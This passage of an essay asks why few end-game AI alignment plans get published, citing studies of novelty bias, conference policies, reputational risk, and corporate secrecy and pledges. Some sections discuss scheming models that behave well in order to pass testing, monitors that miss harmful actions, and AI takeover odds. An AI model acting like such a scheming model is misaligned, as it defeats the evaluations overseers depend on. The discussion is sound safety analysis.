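Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was. To estimate the effect of novelty, they used the 689 pairs with enough background information and adjusted for factors such as the topic and the author's earlier publications. The estimate was about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. They thought the most likely explanation was that evaluators misjudge ideas far outside what they know. They also conceded that very novel research may simply have worse prospects on average, in which case the lower scores would be accurate.

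Their finding about expertise is better supported because it comes directly from the random assignment. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own fields, probably because they noticed more problems. The effect on a broad plan is unclear, since each reviewer might criticize the section they know best but might also be generous about the rest.

### Credit that arrives late

Citations are the other main measure of a researcher's success. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) studied how quickly novel papers gain them, following 1,056,936 articles from 2001, across all disciplines, for 14 years. The researchers counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of distant journals. Only 11% of articles made any new combination. They classed articles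 that scored in the top 1% of their field as highly novel.

Highly novel articles had 40% higher odds than ordinary articles of being among the most cited 1% in their field. They were less likely to be in that group during the first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to pull ahead. Highly novel articles also appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often recent articles in a journal are cited. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that leading journals resist novel work, although researchers may also have chosen to send it elsewhere.

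A committee that judges a young researcher on three years of citations would therefore see highly novel work when its citation record is weakest. The delay could be more serious for alignment plans, because an author who takes Hobbhahn's 2027 scenario seriously can't expect much career benefit from citations that arrive in 2029.

Highly novel articles also carry a risk that the averages don't show. Their citation counts varied 15% more than those of ordinary articles. A tenured professor can wait for the occasional success, but someone whose contract ends in two years may not be able to.

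### Longer grants and riskier research

Grants could in principle protect people from this pressure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding US life scientists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually fund a specific project for three to five years, expect defined results, and often want preliminary evidence first. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, funds a person for five years and typically renews at least once. Its scientists can change direction freely, and if it ends their funding, it gives them two more years to find other support.

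In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, though his funding would have ended if he had failed. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method worked, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for it. His case can be read as an example of bad incentives, although he ignored them.

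The statistical comparison covers 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. According to MIT News, the researchers followed them until 2006 and compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes, along with a smaller group on a more generous NIH grant. Relative to the prize winners, HHMI support raised total publications by 39% and publications in the most cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more articles that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Their research also used newer keywords, as one would expect if they were exploring more.

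HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, though, and the appointment brought money and prestige as well as time. Azoulay and colleagues used statistical matching to reduce these problems, but matching can only adjust for differences they could observe. Nintil, a blog on science and economics, suspects the reported effect is too good to be true and notes that HHMI funds a narrow elite. The same terms might do much less for an average researcher.

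### Broad plans are not always novel

None of these studies looked at end-game plans, and their findings about novelty apply only partly to such plans. Hobbhahn's plan is broad but not very novel, because he relied on improved versions of existing tools. A reviewer might reject it for offering too little that is new. In Boudreau and colleagues' data, a proposal like that could fall at the low end of the novelty range, where a little more novelty would have helped.

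A different measure could lead to the opposite conclusion. If Hobbhahn's reference list combined work on neural networks, computer security and safety culture, Wang and colleagues might count the plan as highly novel even though each step was familiar, and delayed recognition could then be a problem for him. But neither study separates breadth from novelty, so we can't use them to estimate how much a plan loses by covering many subjects.

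The comparison of grants probably carries over better, because it concerns time and freedom to fail. Someone who works on a detailed plan may have nothing to publish for a year, and may then discover that the approach doesn't work. An HHMI-style funder could tolerate that. But three years is enough time to write a serious plan, so for a plan of moderate length, it may matter more whether the funder will accept it as a result even though it isn't a research article. A long grant doesn't by itself ensure that. HHMI gave scientists more freedom over how to produce important research articles, and Azoulay and colleagues measured success by counting those articles.

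### A place for arguments

Since 2024, machine-learning conferences have offered some credit for papers without new results. ICML introduced a separate track that year because many useful contributions did not fit the usual format. The track is for position papers, which argue for a view about what the field should do. NeurIPS added a position paper track in 2025.

ICML's 2026 rules suit plans surprisingly well. Reviewers judge whether the position matters and whether the paper supports it with reasoning and evidence and deals with serious opposing views, but they don't have to agree with it. The organisers also encourage a "Call to Action" that makes clear who needs to take which steps, which is close to BlueDot's definition of a plan.

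In other respects the format suits end-game plans poorly. Papers have the same length limit as in the main track, and the title has to state the position. An end-game plan involves dozens of positions, on questions such as whether models' reasoning will stay readable or how long a lab can wait. Its author could defend one of them well in eight pages, but would struggle to defend them all. ICML also requires a position to be falsifiable, which is a hard requirement to meet for a claim about what will be enough to make future systems safe.

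Judging by their titles, the accepted papers closest to the subject mostly argue for a single change. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists "AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work" among the 2025 papers at ICML (*42nd ICML 2025*, 2025). The ELLIS Institute Tübingen presented "Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents" the next year. In another 2026 paper, Tushita Jha, Rory Švarc and Mateusz Bagiński distinguished three concepts of AI alignment and argued that work which helps with one can set back another. They asked researchers to state the threat they have in mind and the assumptions behind their approach. That would make a plan easier to check, but it is advice on how to describe alignment work, not on how to make AI trustworthy.

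The new tracks are also small. ICML accepted 73 position papers in 2025, about one for every 45 papers in the main track. NeurIPS was much stricter in its first year. Its track chairs, Engelhardt and Gorman, reported 657 submissions in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*. NeurIPS accepted 40 of the 496 that remained after withdrawals and initial screening. That is about 8%, or 6% of all submissions, compared with 24.5% in the main track.

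The organisers deliberately accepted few papers so that they could give each one more attention. They also said that they had turned down some excellent papers that needed specialised expertise or concentrated on technical methods. A detailed alignment plan could easily have fallen into either group. Around 35% of reviewers failed to respond, which delayed decisions so much that some authors missed the deadline to submit elsewhere.

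NeurIPS changed several of these policies for 2026. It planned to bring acceptance standards closer to those of its other tracks, share reviewers with them, and give more weight to how well authors argue their case. It also asked authors to explain why their paper belongs in the position track rather than another, which should be easy for someone submitting a plan. Submissions rose to 969, but detection software flagged every section of 273 of them as containing AI-generated text, and the organisers decided to reject 178 without review. So the rise doesn't necessarily mean that many more people have serious arguments to publish.

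These position-paper tracks offer a rough test of the incentive explanation. If academics were holding back good end-game plans only because no conference would accept them, some should have appeared soon after 2024. None of the eight entries in the LessWrong list of April 2025 came from a position-paper track. The test isn't strong, because ICML had held only one round by then and hiring committees may still value position papers less than ordinary ones. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that the lack of a venue was the only obstacle.

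### arXiv's rule on position papers

Machine learning researchers usually post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, without waiting for peer review, so others can read and cite a paper months before a conference accepts it. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors have to provide proof of acceptance, and without it arXiv will probably reject the submission, according to The Decoder.

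Until then, moderators had accepted such papers at their own discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. The archive's volunteers could no longer keep up with submissions. The library quotes arXiv's explanation that language models have made papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers without new research results. NeurIPS had much the same problem with its position track the following year.

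A moderator could reasonably class an alignment plan as a position paper, even though the rule isn't aimed at such plans. The author would then have to get it accepted at a conference before posting it, and NeurIPS accepted only 8% of position papers in 2025. A long plan might not fit the conference's format. The author could still post it on a personal website or a forum, but a university hiring committee is less likely to count that. Frontier labs would lose less, because they can publish on their own sites and still expect attention.

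This could discourage some plans in future, but it can't account for the existing shortage, which Hobbhahn pointed out ten months before the rule.

### The case for small papers

There is a good argument for rewarding incremental work. Boudreau and colleagues note in their background discussion that scientific knowledge mostly grows by gradual additions within an accepted approach. A small paper makes a claim that other people can check. If the claim is wrong, they can discard it and keep everything else, and if it is right, they can soon build on it. Reviewers who ask for experiments and baselines are trying to protect this process, because an author who skips them can be wrong for years without finding out.

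Plan-writers also depend on incremental research. Hobbhahn could recommend monitoring and tests for scheming only because other people had developed and written about early versions. If the best researchers had all spent those years writing plans, there would have been fewer tools to include in them.

The argument for incremental work is strongest where failures are easy to see. If users can trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, researchers can count how often the trick works, try a fix and count again. A series of modest papers can lower that rate. This approach stops working if a model schemes successfully, because the count would then miss its failures.

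Small results can also add up to less than they seem to. Suppose two teams each publish a monitor that catches 90% of a model's harmful actions. A lab that uses both will miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1) if the monitors fail independently, but it will still miss 10% if they miss the same actions. Both papers could be correct and deserve acceptance, and neither team would have had much reason to test the monitors together.

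A third team could run that test and publish it, with an experiment and two obvious baselines. Some planning work can therefore be turned into ordinary papers, and researchers who want to plan within the existing norms could start there. It is much harder to write such papers about the decisions that follow, such as whether a lab should delay its next model when the combined monitors miss 10%, and how it should use the delay.

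## The reputational risk of a plan that is visibly wrong

A researcher who writes about such decisions anyway, and joins them into a full plan, gives critics a lot to attack. If they show that one step fails, she may lose standing. She might then get fewer job offers, lose a grant, or have fewer readers for her next essay.

How much criticism hurts a researcher's reputation depends on what they claimed. Someone who writes a research agenda claims only that certain problems deserve work, so a critic can show that one of them is a dead end without discrediting the rest. Researchers who propose an end-game plan claim that its steps are together enough, so the whole plan fails if one step fails and nothing can replace it. A critic can usually explain such a failure in a sentence or two that other people will remember.

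### Ten steps at 90% each

Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of working. The chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the author has about a 65% chance of getting at least one step wrong. If she had written a paper about a single step, her chance of being wrong would have been 10%. She is far more likely to be embarrassed by the plan, even though she is equally careful in both cases.

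Fallbacks change the result a lot. If each step has a backup that works half the time when the first method fails, each step succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

| Backup for each step | Chance that each step works | Chance that the plan works | Chance that at least one first-choice method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% | 65% |
| Works half the time | 95% | 60% | 65% |
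| Works 90% of the time | 99% | 90% | 65% |

The last column stays the same because backups don't improve the first-choice methods. Backups protect the plan more than its author's reputation. A reader who asks whether the plan would work should be much more impressed by the bottom row than the top one, but a reader who is looking for mistakes will find just as many in both.

The steps in a real plan are rarely independent. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 90% chance of being true, and nothing else can go wrong, the plan has a 90% chance of working even without backups. But a backup that rests on the same assumption adds nothing, as when a second monitor misses the same actions as the first.

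Critics can also misuse the multiplication by dividing a plan into twenty smaller steps, keeping the 90% for each, and announcing that the plan has a 12% chance of working. A plan with a 35% chance may still be the best available, since people without a plan also need many things to go right.

### OpenAI's plan of August 2022

Reactions to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, are fairly easy to trace. They admitted that nobody knew an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought finding one would probably be very difficult. Instead, they wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and hand over more and more of the work to it.

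They described three parts. The first was training models on human feedback. OpenAI had already done this with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions, and people preferred its answers to those of a model 100 times larger. The authors did not expect human feedback to be enough for AGI, because it only works if people can judge the answers.

The second part was therefore to train models to help people judge. In one OpenAI experiment, people found 50% more flaws in a model's summaries when they could read the model's critiques of its own work.

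The third part was to train models to do alignment research themselves. This relied on the assumptions that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it, and that a system could be good at this research while being narrower than AGI and therefore easier to align.

OpenAI also published a list of ways the approach could go wrong. AI assistants might amplify small errors in their own judgement, and lessons from current models might not carry over if AI changed abruptly. Even the least capable model that could help with alignment research might be too dangerous to use unless it was already aligned. OpenAI would then get little help from its own systems.

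Yudkowsky and Soares rejected OpenAI's plan, which they summarised as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but they praised OpenAI for publishing it and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. In Rob Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, they also challenged readers to criticise OpenAI's plan first. They hoped readers would find all the important flaws, so that a critique from Yudkowsky and Soares would be unnecessary.

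The readers who accepted the invitation found many flaws. One argued that OpenAI could choose between models only by their behaviour, and that an intelligent scheming model would behave well in order to be released. On this argument, P(good behaviour | aligned) is about the same as P(good behaviour | misaligned). By Bayes' rule, observing good behaviour multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by the ratio of these two probabilities. If the ratio is 1, odds of one to nine stay at one to nine even after the model passes a thousand tests.

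Another reader wrote a numbered list of objections and deleted one at random, to discourage people from treating such lists as complete. The biggest objection was that OpenAI relied on trial and error, which the reader thought made sense only if the plan was very unlikely to fail or any failure would come with a clear warning. A more general complaint was that OpenAI had not said how it would notice a false assumption, or what would then force it to change course. An AI that speeds up alignment research could also speed up work on making AI more capable. The reader called the document "just a meta-plan" because it amounted to building something smarter and then trying again.

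A third critic, on the EA Forum, used the many-steps argument. The critic listed six things that had to go right, from building the assistant to deciding what people should eventually do with very powerful AI, and expected a catastrophe if any of them went wrong. The critic thought OpenAI had adequately covered one of the six and left out three. Even if each step had a 90% chance of success, the plan would have only a 53% chance.

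OpenAI had defenders too. In the LessWrong thread *OpenAI's alignment plans*, someone pointed out that its researchers were getting hands-on experience with systems that kept improving, and thought this approach was plausible.

The tone of the replies is evidence about the supposed penalty. The reader with the numbered list considered the trial-and-error approach suicidal, but strongly endorsed writing the plan up and thanked the people who had done it. Another didn't expect the plan to work as stated but thought OpenAI's alignment team deserved credit for publishing it. Leike thanked everyone for the critiques, asked for more, and published a longer defence. OpenAI later made him co-leader of a larger alignment team, so the criticism evidently did not ruin his career there.

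This is only one case, though, and the people who wrote the plan were unusually well protected because their company's managers did not need LessWrong's approval. We also can't learn from public comments what people said about the plan in private or while deciding whom to hire.

The exchange was also unequal, because MIRI had no alignment plan of its own for OpenAI to criticise. When a reader asked about one, a MIRI staff member said it currently had none. MIRI had committed fully to certain research directions in 2017 and concluded in late 2020 that they were progressing too slowly to leave much hope. The staff member drew a reasonable distinction, arguing that a plan matters most for organisations that are trying to build AGI, which MIRI was not. MIRI's leaders had given up on a major research effort of their own, however, and people still cared what they thought.

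### Criticism of plans that nobody wrote

Earlier in 2022, Soares had reviewed many researchers' approaches one by one in "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge". He mainly asked whether each approach dealt with what he calls the "sharp left turn", a problem he had described in his previous essay, "A central AI alignment problem". He expects that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in areas far beyond their training, and that their alignment will not carry over along with their abilities.

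Soares thought most of the proposals did not attempt the hard part of alignment. For instance, the researcher Eric Drexler has proposed dividing AI into separate services, none of which pursues long-term goals of its own. Soares answered that either the services would be too weak to matter, or one of them would be general enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. He expected Wentworth's research on how minds form concepts to fail, but considered it a real attempt at the hard part.

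Soares also tried to keep his criticism from becoming a punishment. He called everyone whose plans he discussed commendable, and he rejected the idea that someone who "takes a bad swing at the problem" is more to blame for civilisation's failure than someone who never tries. If the whole field agreed, the reputational risk of publishing a flawed plan would largely disappear.

Soares presented other researchers' alignment approaches as dialogues with imaginary versions of them, and warned that he was probably getting some of the approaches wrong. Some of the researchers agreed. A contributor to a paper on truthful AI, which Soares had treated as a proposal for alignment, replied that training an AI to be truthful was never meant as a plan for the central problems. Wentworth said that he spent most of his time on work other than the project his imaginary version described. Another reader said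 they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of invented paraphrases instead of real quotations.

These complaints weaken the incentive explanation, because staying silent did not protect some of the people Soares criticised. They had never published an end-game plan, so he worked out what he thought their plans must be and criticised those. Publishing a plan would at least have let them describe it in their own words.

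Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), objected instead that Soares's arguments about why alignment is hard were too vague to engage with. He granted that Soares could fairly say the same about ARC's hopes of a solution. ARC worked on eliciting latent knowledge, which Soares had said would probably stop working after a sharp left turn. For Christiano, being concrete means giving examples of a difficulty and showing how it defeats particular approaches. ARC's researchers wrote down algorithms that were supposed to solve a problem, looked for cases in which the algorithms did the wrong thing, and tried again.

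When researchers work like this, broken proposals are routine and probably do little damage to their authors' reputations. Publishing a plan is riskier because most readers see one version and never hear about the next.

Yudkowsky complains that authors won't say what task their AI is for. Until they do, he has to answer every version of the plan, which is partly why his 2018 objections to Christiano's approach were very long. A specific plan is easier to criticize because critics can go straight to its weakest step.

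### Shlegeris's regret and Alexander's missing name

In early 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gave a conference talk about his favourite plan for aligning very powerful AI. He imagined a company that could soon build such a system and which feared that somebody else would cause a disaster if it waited. The company would use AI to help people evaluate the system's work. It would also stage apparent opportunities for the system to do something catastrophic, and see whether the system took them.

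When Shlegeris published the transcript, he added an introduction expressing one major regret, that he had been "way too blasé" about the risks. He thought that if labs followed this kind of plan and deployed such AI within ten years, there was a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover, and that imposing this risk on everyone else was totally unacceptable. Conversations with two colleagues made him notice that he had lost sight of how bad those odds were, partly because he spent so much time arguing with people whose estimates were much higher.

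Shlegeris was embarrassed because he had sounded comfortable with a terrible risk, not because anyone had shown that a step in his plan would fail. Researchers rarely face this danger when they publish ordinary work, such as a monitoring technique, because they don't have to say what chance of catastrophe they would tolerate. An honest planner more or less has to, and critics can quote her number as if she approved of it. Despite his regret, Shlegeris left the talk up, still thought that labs would probably do something even riskier, and was already working on a more detailed proposal.

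Concern about publicity also influenced the author list of a more recent plan. The blogger Scott Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, a well-known forecast scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also wrote parts of the group's "AI 2040: Plan A", its account of the best course of action up to 2040, but his name is not on it. He explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that he had written less of it than of AI 2027, and that leaving him off would let him discuss the plan as he liked "with less PR blowback".

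Alexander wasn't hiding his part in the plan, since he told all his readers about it and said he was proud of it. He doesn't say who would have suffered the blowback, and the arrangement may have been meant to protect the AI Futures Project from his opinions. But the group did worry about looking strange. It kept the question of how to divide up galaxies out of the main text because it thought policymakers in Washington would find the topic weird.

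Alexander thought the plan was "a crazy thing to try releasing". The justification he remembered best was that it would set a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes something else, people can ask whether it would lead to an outcome as good. This is a sensible answer to the objection that a plan with many steps will probably be wrong somewhere, because critics would compare the plan with an alternative instead of with perfection.

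### Do scientists lose their reputations for being wrong?

Nobody seems to have measured what happens to people who publish failed alignment plans. The closest experiments are about failed replications, in which other scientists repeat a study and don't get the same result. Adam Fetterman, a social psychologist, said in the Science News article *In science, a lack of replication shouldn't kill your reputation* that people on social media mock such failures and equate them with incompetence or cheating.

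*The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) surveyed 281 published scientists, recruited mostly through psychology channels, to find out whether scientists overestimate this harm to reputation. Some imagined that another lab had failed to replicate a finding of their own that they were proud of, and the rest imagined this happening to someone else's prominent finding. In half of the scenarios, the original scientist then posted a comment admitting they were probably wrong, while in the other half they still believed in the effect.

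Participants then answered 15 questions, such as whether people would suspect questionable practices or avoid working with the scientist. On a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most damaging, those who imagined their own failure gave an average of 2.87, while those who judged someone else gave 2.24. The scientists expected harsher treatment than they said they would give. The gap was widest for suspicion of the scientist's other work, at 2.96 against 2.16.

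When participants judged someone else, that person's admission of the mistake reduced the damage from 2.38 to 2.09. Participants who imagined their own failure expected an admission to make almost no difference.

Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that scientists overestimate the reputational damage. That is plausible, but one group predicted how other scientists would react, while the other described how they themselves would react. Part of the gap between their answers could come from people thinking they are more forgiving than they are.

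A larger project by Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, surveyed 4,786 US adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers. Participants first rated the ability and ethics of an imaginary Researcher X, who had published an interesting finding. They then rated X again after various later events. Among the adults, the ratings changed as follows, in standard deviations:

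| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher replicated the finding | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X failed to replicate it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X failed to replicate it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without following up | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing a failure raised X's perceived ability about as much as having someone else confirm the result. When another researcher failed to replicate the finding, X's ratings dropped most if X criticised the attempt, and rose if X conceded the point or ran a follow-up study. The psychology researchers mostly gave similar answers, but were more forgiving if X simply moved on.

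Asked to compare a scientist with boring but certain results and one with exciting but uncertain results, more of the researchers thought the first was the better scientist. But they expected the second to have a better chance of getting and keeping a job. If they're right, being bold and sometimes wrong may even help a career, at least for someone who has results to show.

These findings should slightly reassure someone considering writing a plan. If a step fails and she admits it and revises the plan, people may think better of her than before, provided they react to plans as they do to experiments. They may react differently, because a failed replication produces data that both sides can examine, while a dispute over a plan often ends with both sides still convinced. Leike could not honestly concede that his approach was wrong, because he still believed in it, and in both studies the scientists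 who stood by their findings came off worse.

Ebersole and colleagues also left relevant questions to later research, such as what happens when rival camps have formed around a finding and how much a scientist's earlier reputation matters. The reactions to OpenAI's plan show that alignment has rival camps.

### Do prominent critics silence other people?

The 2022 challenge led to an argument about this on the EA Forum. It began when a reader asked why MIRI had not shown the post to the labs before publishing it. Another reader objected to any norm of doing so. This reader had learned from interviews with many people who post on LessWrong and the EA Forum that the expectation doubled or tripled the effort of writing about organisations, and had several times prevented people from saying something important.

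Bensinger agreed and went further. He wanted people in effective altruism to "tip-toe less", state their current impressions and let others correct them in public. He argued that newcomers tend to copy established people, so established people should show that making mistakes in public is fine.

One reader thought this would have the opposite effect, because the community takes MIRI seriously whatever it writes and Bensinger was risking little. When prominent people's criticisms carry a lot of weight even if flawed, less established people who disagree are more likely to keep quiet. The reader suggested that MIRI look for flawed but promising work by little-known authors and explain what was valuable in it. Bensinger liked the idea and wanted to do that as well.

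Neither side had much evidence. The interviews covered the downsides of sharing drafts, not the fear of being wrong. Both effects could well be real, because its bluntness may encourage newcomers who agree with MIRI and intimidate those who disagree. If so, the plans that never get written would mostly be those MIRI's leaders would dislike. Critics can reject a plan and still praise its publication, as MIRI's leaders did with OpenAI's, but OpenAI was already famous and needed the encouragement less than an unknown author would.

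Some replies to the challenge suggest that the nervousness is real. One person called their response "very amateur and probably very dumb". Another, after about three hours of work, said the result was probably quite bad and not worth most readers' time. They were this apologetic even though Yudkowsky had invited such responses and they were only criticising someone else's plan. Some of the modesty may just be forum etiquette, since people there often begin with a note on how confident they are.

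### Why a newcomer risks more

A newcomer has reason to be more nervous than Leike or Soares, because people know little else about her. Suppose a funder rates researchers with the formula (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), a standard way to estimate a success rate from a short record. An established researcher with 18 successes in 20 attempts rates 86%, and a newcomer with one success in one attempt rates 67%. If each then publishes a plan that fails, the established researcher drops to 83% and the newcomer to 50%.

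The newcomer also gains more if her plan works, because her rating rises to 75%. But a plan with ten steps and no backups has only a 35% chance of working, so her expected rating after publishing it is about 59%. If she published a paper on a single step, which has a 90% chance of working, her expected rating would be about 73%. The established researcher's expected rating falls only from 86% to 84% if he publishes the plan, a drop he might well accept.

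The newcomer loses standing partly because the funder mistakenly counts a failed ten-step plan the same as a failed paper. A funder who knew that about two in three such plans fail would hold the failure against her much less, and might judge the quality of the individual steps instead. But so few people have published end-game plans that funders have had little chance to learn the normal failure rate.

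## Secrecy and commercial caution in AI companies

Researchers who work for a company also have to consider how publishing a plan could harm their employer. A newcomer who posts a plan that fails loses some standing, but if Google DeepMind published the same plan as company policy, rivals could copy it, lawyers could quote it in court, and journalists could check whether the company was following it.

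Secrecy and commercial caution can each keep an AI company from publishing an end-game alignment plan. Secrecy applies when someone knows something relevant but isn't allowed to publish it. Commercial caution can block even a plan that contains no secrets, because by publishing it the company would be promising to do what it only intends to do, or admitting to worries it has kept private.

Suppose a lab writes in a draft plan that it will stop training if its monitors miss more than 1% of a model's harmful actions, and notes that they currently miss 4%. The lab keeps the monitors' design secret because it would help someone evade them. The rule reveals almost nothing about that design, but it commits the lab to stopping, and the 4% figure shows that the lab is failing its own test. A regulator might ask why training is continuing, and an investor would want to know what a stop would cost.

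The lab can protect its secrets by leaving the design of the monitors out of the plan. But if it left out the rule to address its commercial concerns, little of the plan would remain.

Secrecy and commercial caution in AI companies could affect many of the people able to write an end-game plan. One LessWrong commenter guessed that frontier labs employ more than half of the talent in AI safety.

### Publication review at Google DeepMind

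Companies with research labs usually check papers before submission so that staff don't accidentally reveal trade secrets. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made these checks much stricter. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

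By 2025, DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces these details and a current researcher's remark that they couldn't imagine DeepMind releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, a former DeepMind researcher complains that the company now cares more about products and less about sharing results for the public good.

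DeepMind withheld some papers entirely. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models, which is ordinary secrecy. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays that DeepMind also held back work in which Google's models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Commercial caution explains those cases better than secrecy does, because rivals can't build a better chatbot just from learning that Gemini did badly on a test.

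An end-game plan might be harder to get approved than most papers because it concerns so many departments. Suppose research, security, legal and public relations must all approve it, and each would approve 80% of such plans. If they decide independently, the chance that all four approve is about 41% (0.8⁴). An author who expects this might cut the riskiest steps in advance, or never start. Delay also does more harm when time is short. A six-month embargo would have used up about a quarter of the time between Hobbhahn's post and his 2027 date for AGI.

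The Financial Times story, though, was about research that could help or embarrass a competitor, not alignment plans. Google DeepMind published its long paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" in the same month, so a broad safety document could evidently get through review, although outsiders can't tell what reviewers removed from it.

### Information hazards

An information hazard is the risk that publishing true information will do harm. In AI safety, people mostly worry that an idea for controlling an advanced system will also help others build one sooner. This worry can keep people from sharing ideas even when they have no commercial reason for secrecy.

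In 2018, MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would keep most new results internal unless someone made a case for releasing them. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how intelligent systems pursue goals, and it feared that the answers might speed up AI development. It also wanted its researchers to follow an idea without constantly asking whether it was safe to share.

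The drawback of this policy became clearer once MIRI concluded in late 2020 that the work was going too slowly. Outsiders had seen little of the private research, so they couldn't judge whether the ideas were bad or whether someone else might have made them work. They also had no easy way to check whether an idea was too dangerous to publish.

When MIRI's leaders challenged the labs to publish plans in 2022, they accepted two reasons for being vague. Rob Bensinger explained that a plan may rest on a private view of how AGI works, and publishing that view could help others build AGI. A public document may also lack the room to justify a strange but good idea, and readers who first see a weak version of it may dismiss it permanently, which Bensinger called "immunizing" people. He thought labs could be vague about such parts and still say far more than that they would be very conscientious once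 they had an AGI in front of them.

Seth Herd hesitated to publish his account of two alignment plans that he thought had received too little attention. He worried that people would use a promising but untested plan as an excuse to build AI at full speed. The first plan is for agents built from language models. It gives the agent its goals in plain language and uses separate checks to review what the agent intends to do. The second finds an AI's own concept of something like human flourishing and makes that concept what the AI values.

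He published anyway. He thought it was important to be honest with people he hoped to cooperate with, and that a plan requiring few resources could do a lot of good. If a safety method requires few extra resources, most developers might adopt it without a law or a treaty.

The decision to publish a plan can be close, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that labs adopt the plan, which would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and a 50% chance that it makes them complacent, which would raise the risk by 3. In expectation, adoption lowers the risk by 2 points and complacency raises it by 1.5, so publishing helps slightly. If complacency raised the risk by 5 points instead of 3, publishing would do more harm than good. Herd had no way to measure any of these figures.

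### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the problem of steering AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI said it would give the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The announcement included a deadline, a budget and named leaders, which most statements by AI companies lack, though it was not an end-game plan.

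The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all the company's computing power. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and 1,000 units by 2027, the whole pledge would come to 20 units, or 2% of the later total. OpenAI could also provide most of it at the end of the four years without breaking the pledge.

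Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. A LessWrong writer who tracks AI companies' promises concluded that the team had never received the promised share of computing power. When US senators asked about the pledge that year, OpenAI answered that it had always meant the computing power for safety work across the company and still upheld the commitment.

The same writer at first called this answer gaslighting. He corrected himself after finding that the original announcement did say OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. He still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge. In his view, OpenAI had promised the computing power for research on aligning superintelligence, so everyday safety work on current products shouldn't count.

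A lawyer at another lab could easily conclude from this that publishing specific numbers is risky. If OpenAI had announced the team without a figure, the senators would have had much less to ask about. But the figure also let outsiders notice that something might have gone wrong, and public plans are useful largely because they allow this.

OpenAI reported in 2026 that monitoring its models takes extra computing power equal to 20% of what it uses to run the monitored models. This figure is unrelated to the 20% pledge. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose how much of its total computing power it monitors, so outsiders again can't convert the percentage into an amount.

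### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. Anthropic dropped that pledge in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

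Anthropic's reasons concerned the rest of the world more than its own models. Governments had been slow to act on AI, and politicians had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. Some of the stronger safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody could currently protect model weights against the most capable governments without help from national security agencies. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic intends to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

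A simple game shows why a company might regret an unconditional promise to pause. Suppose two labs each decide whether to pause, and these are the gains to Lab A:

| | Lab B continues | Lab B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A continues** | 5 | 9 |
| **Lab A pauses** | 1 | 7 |

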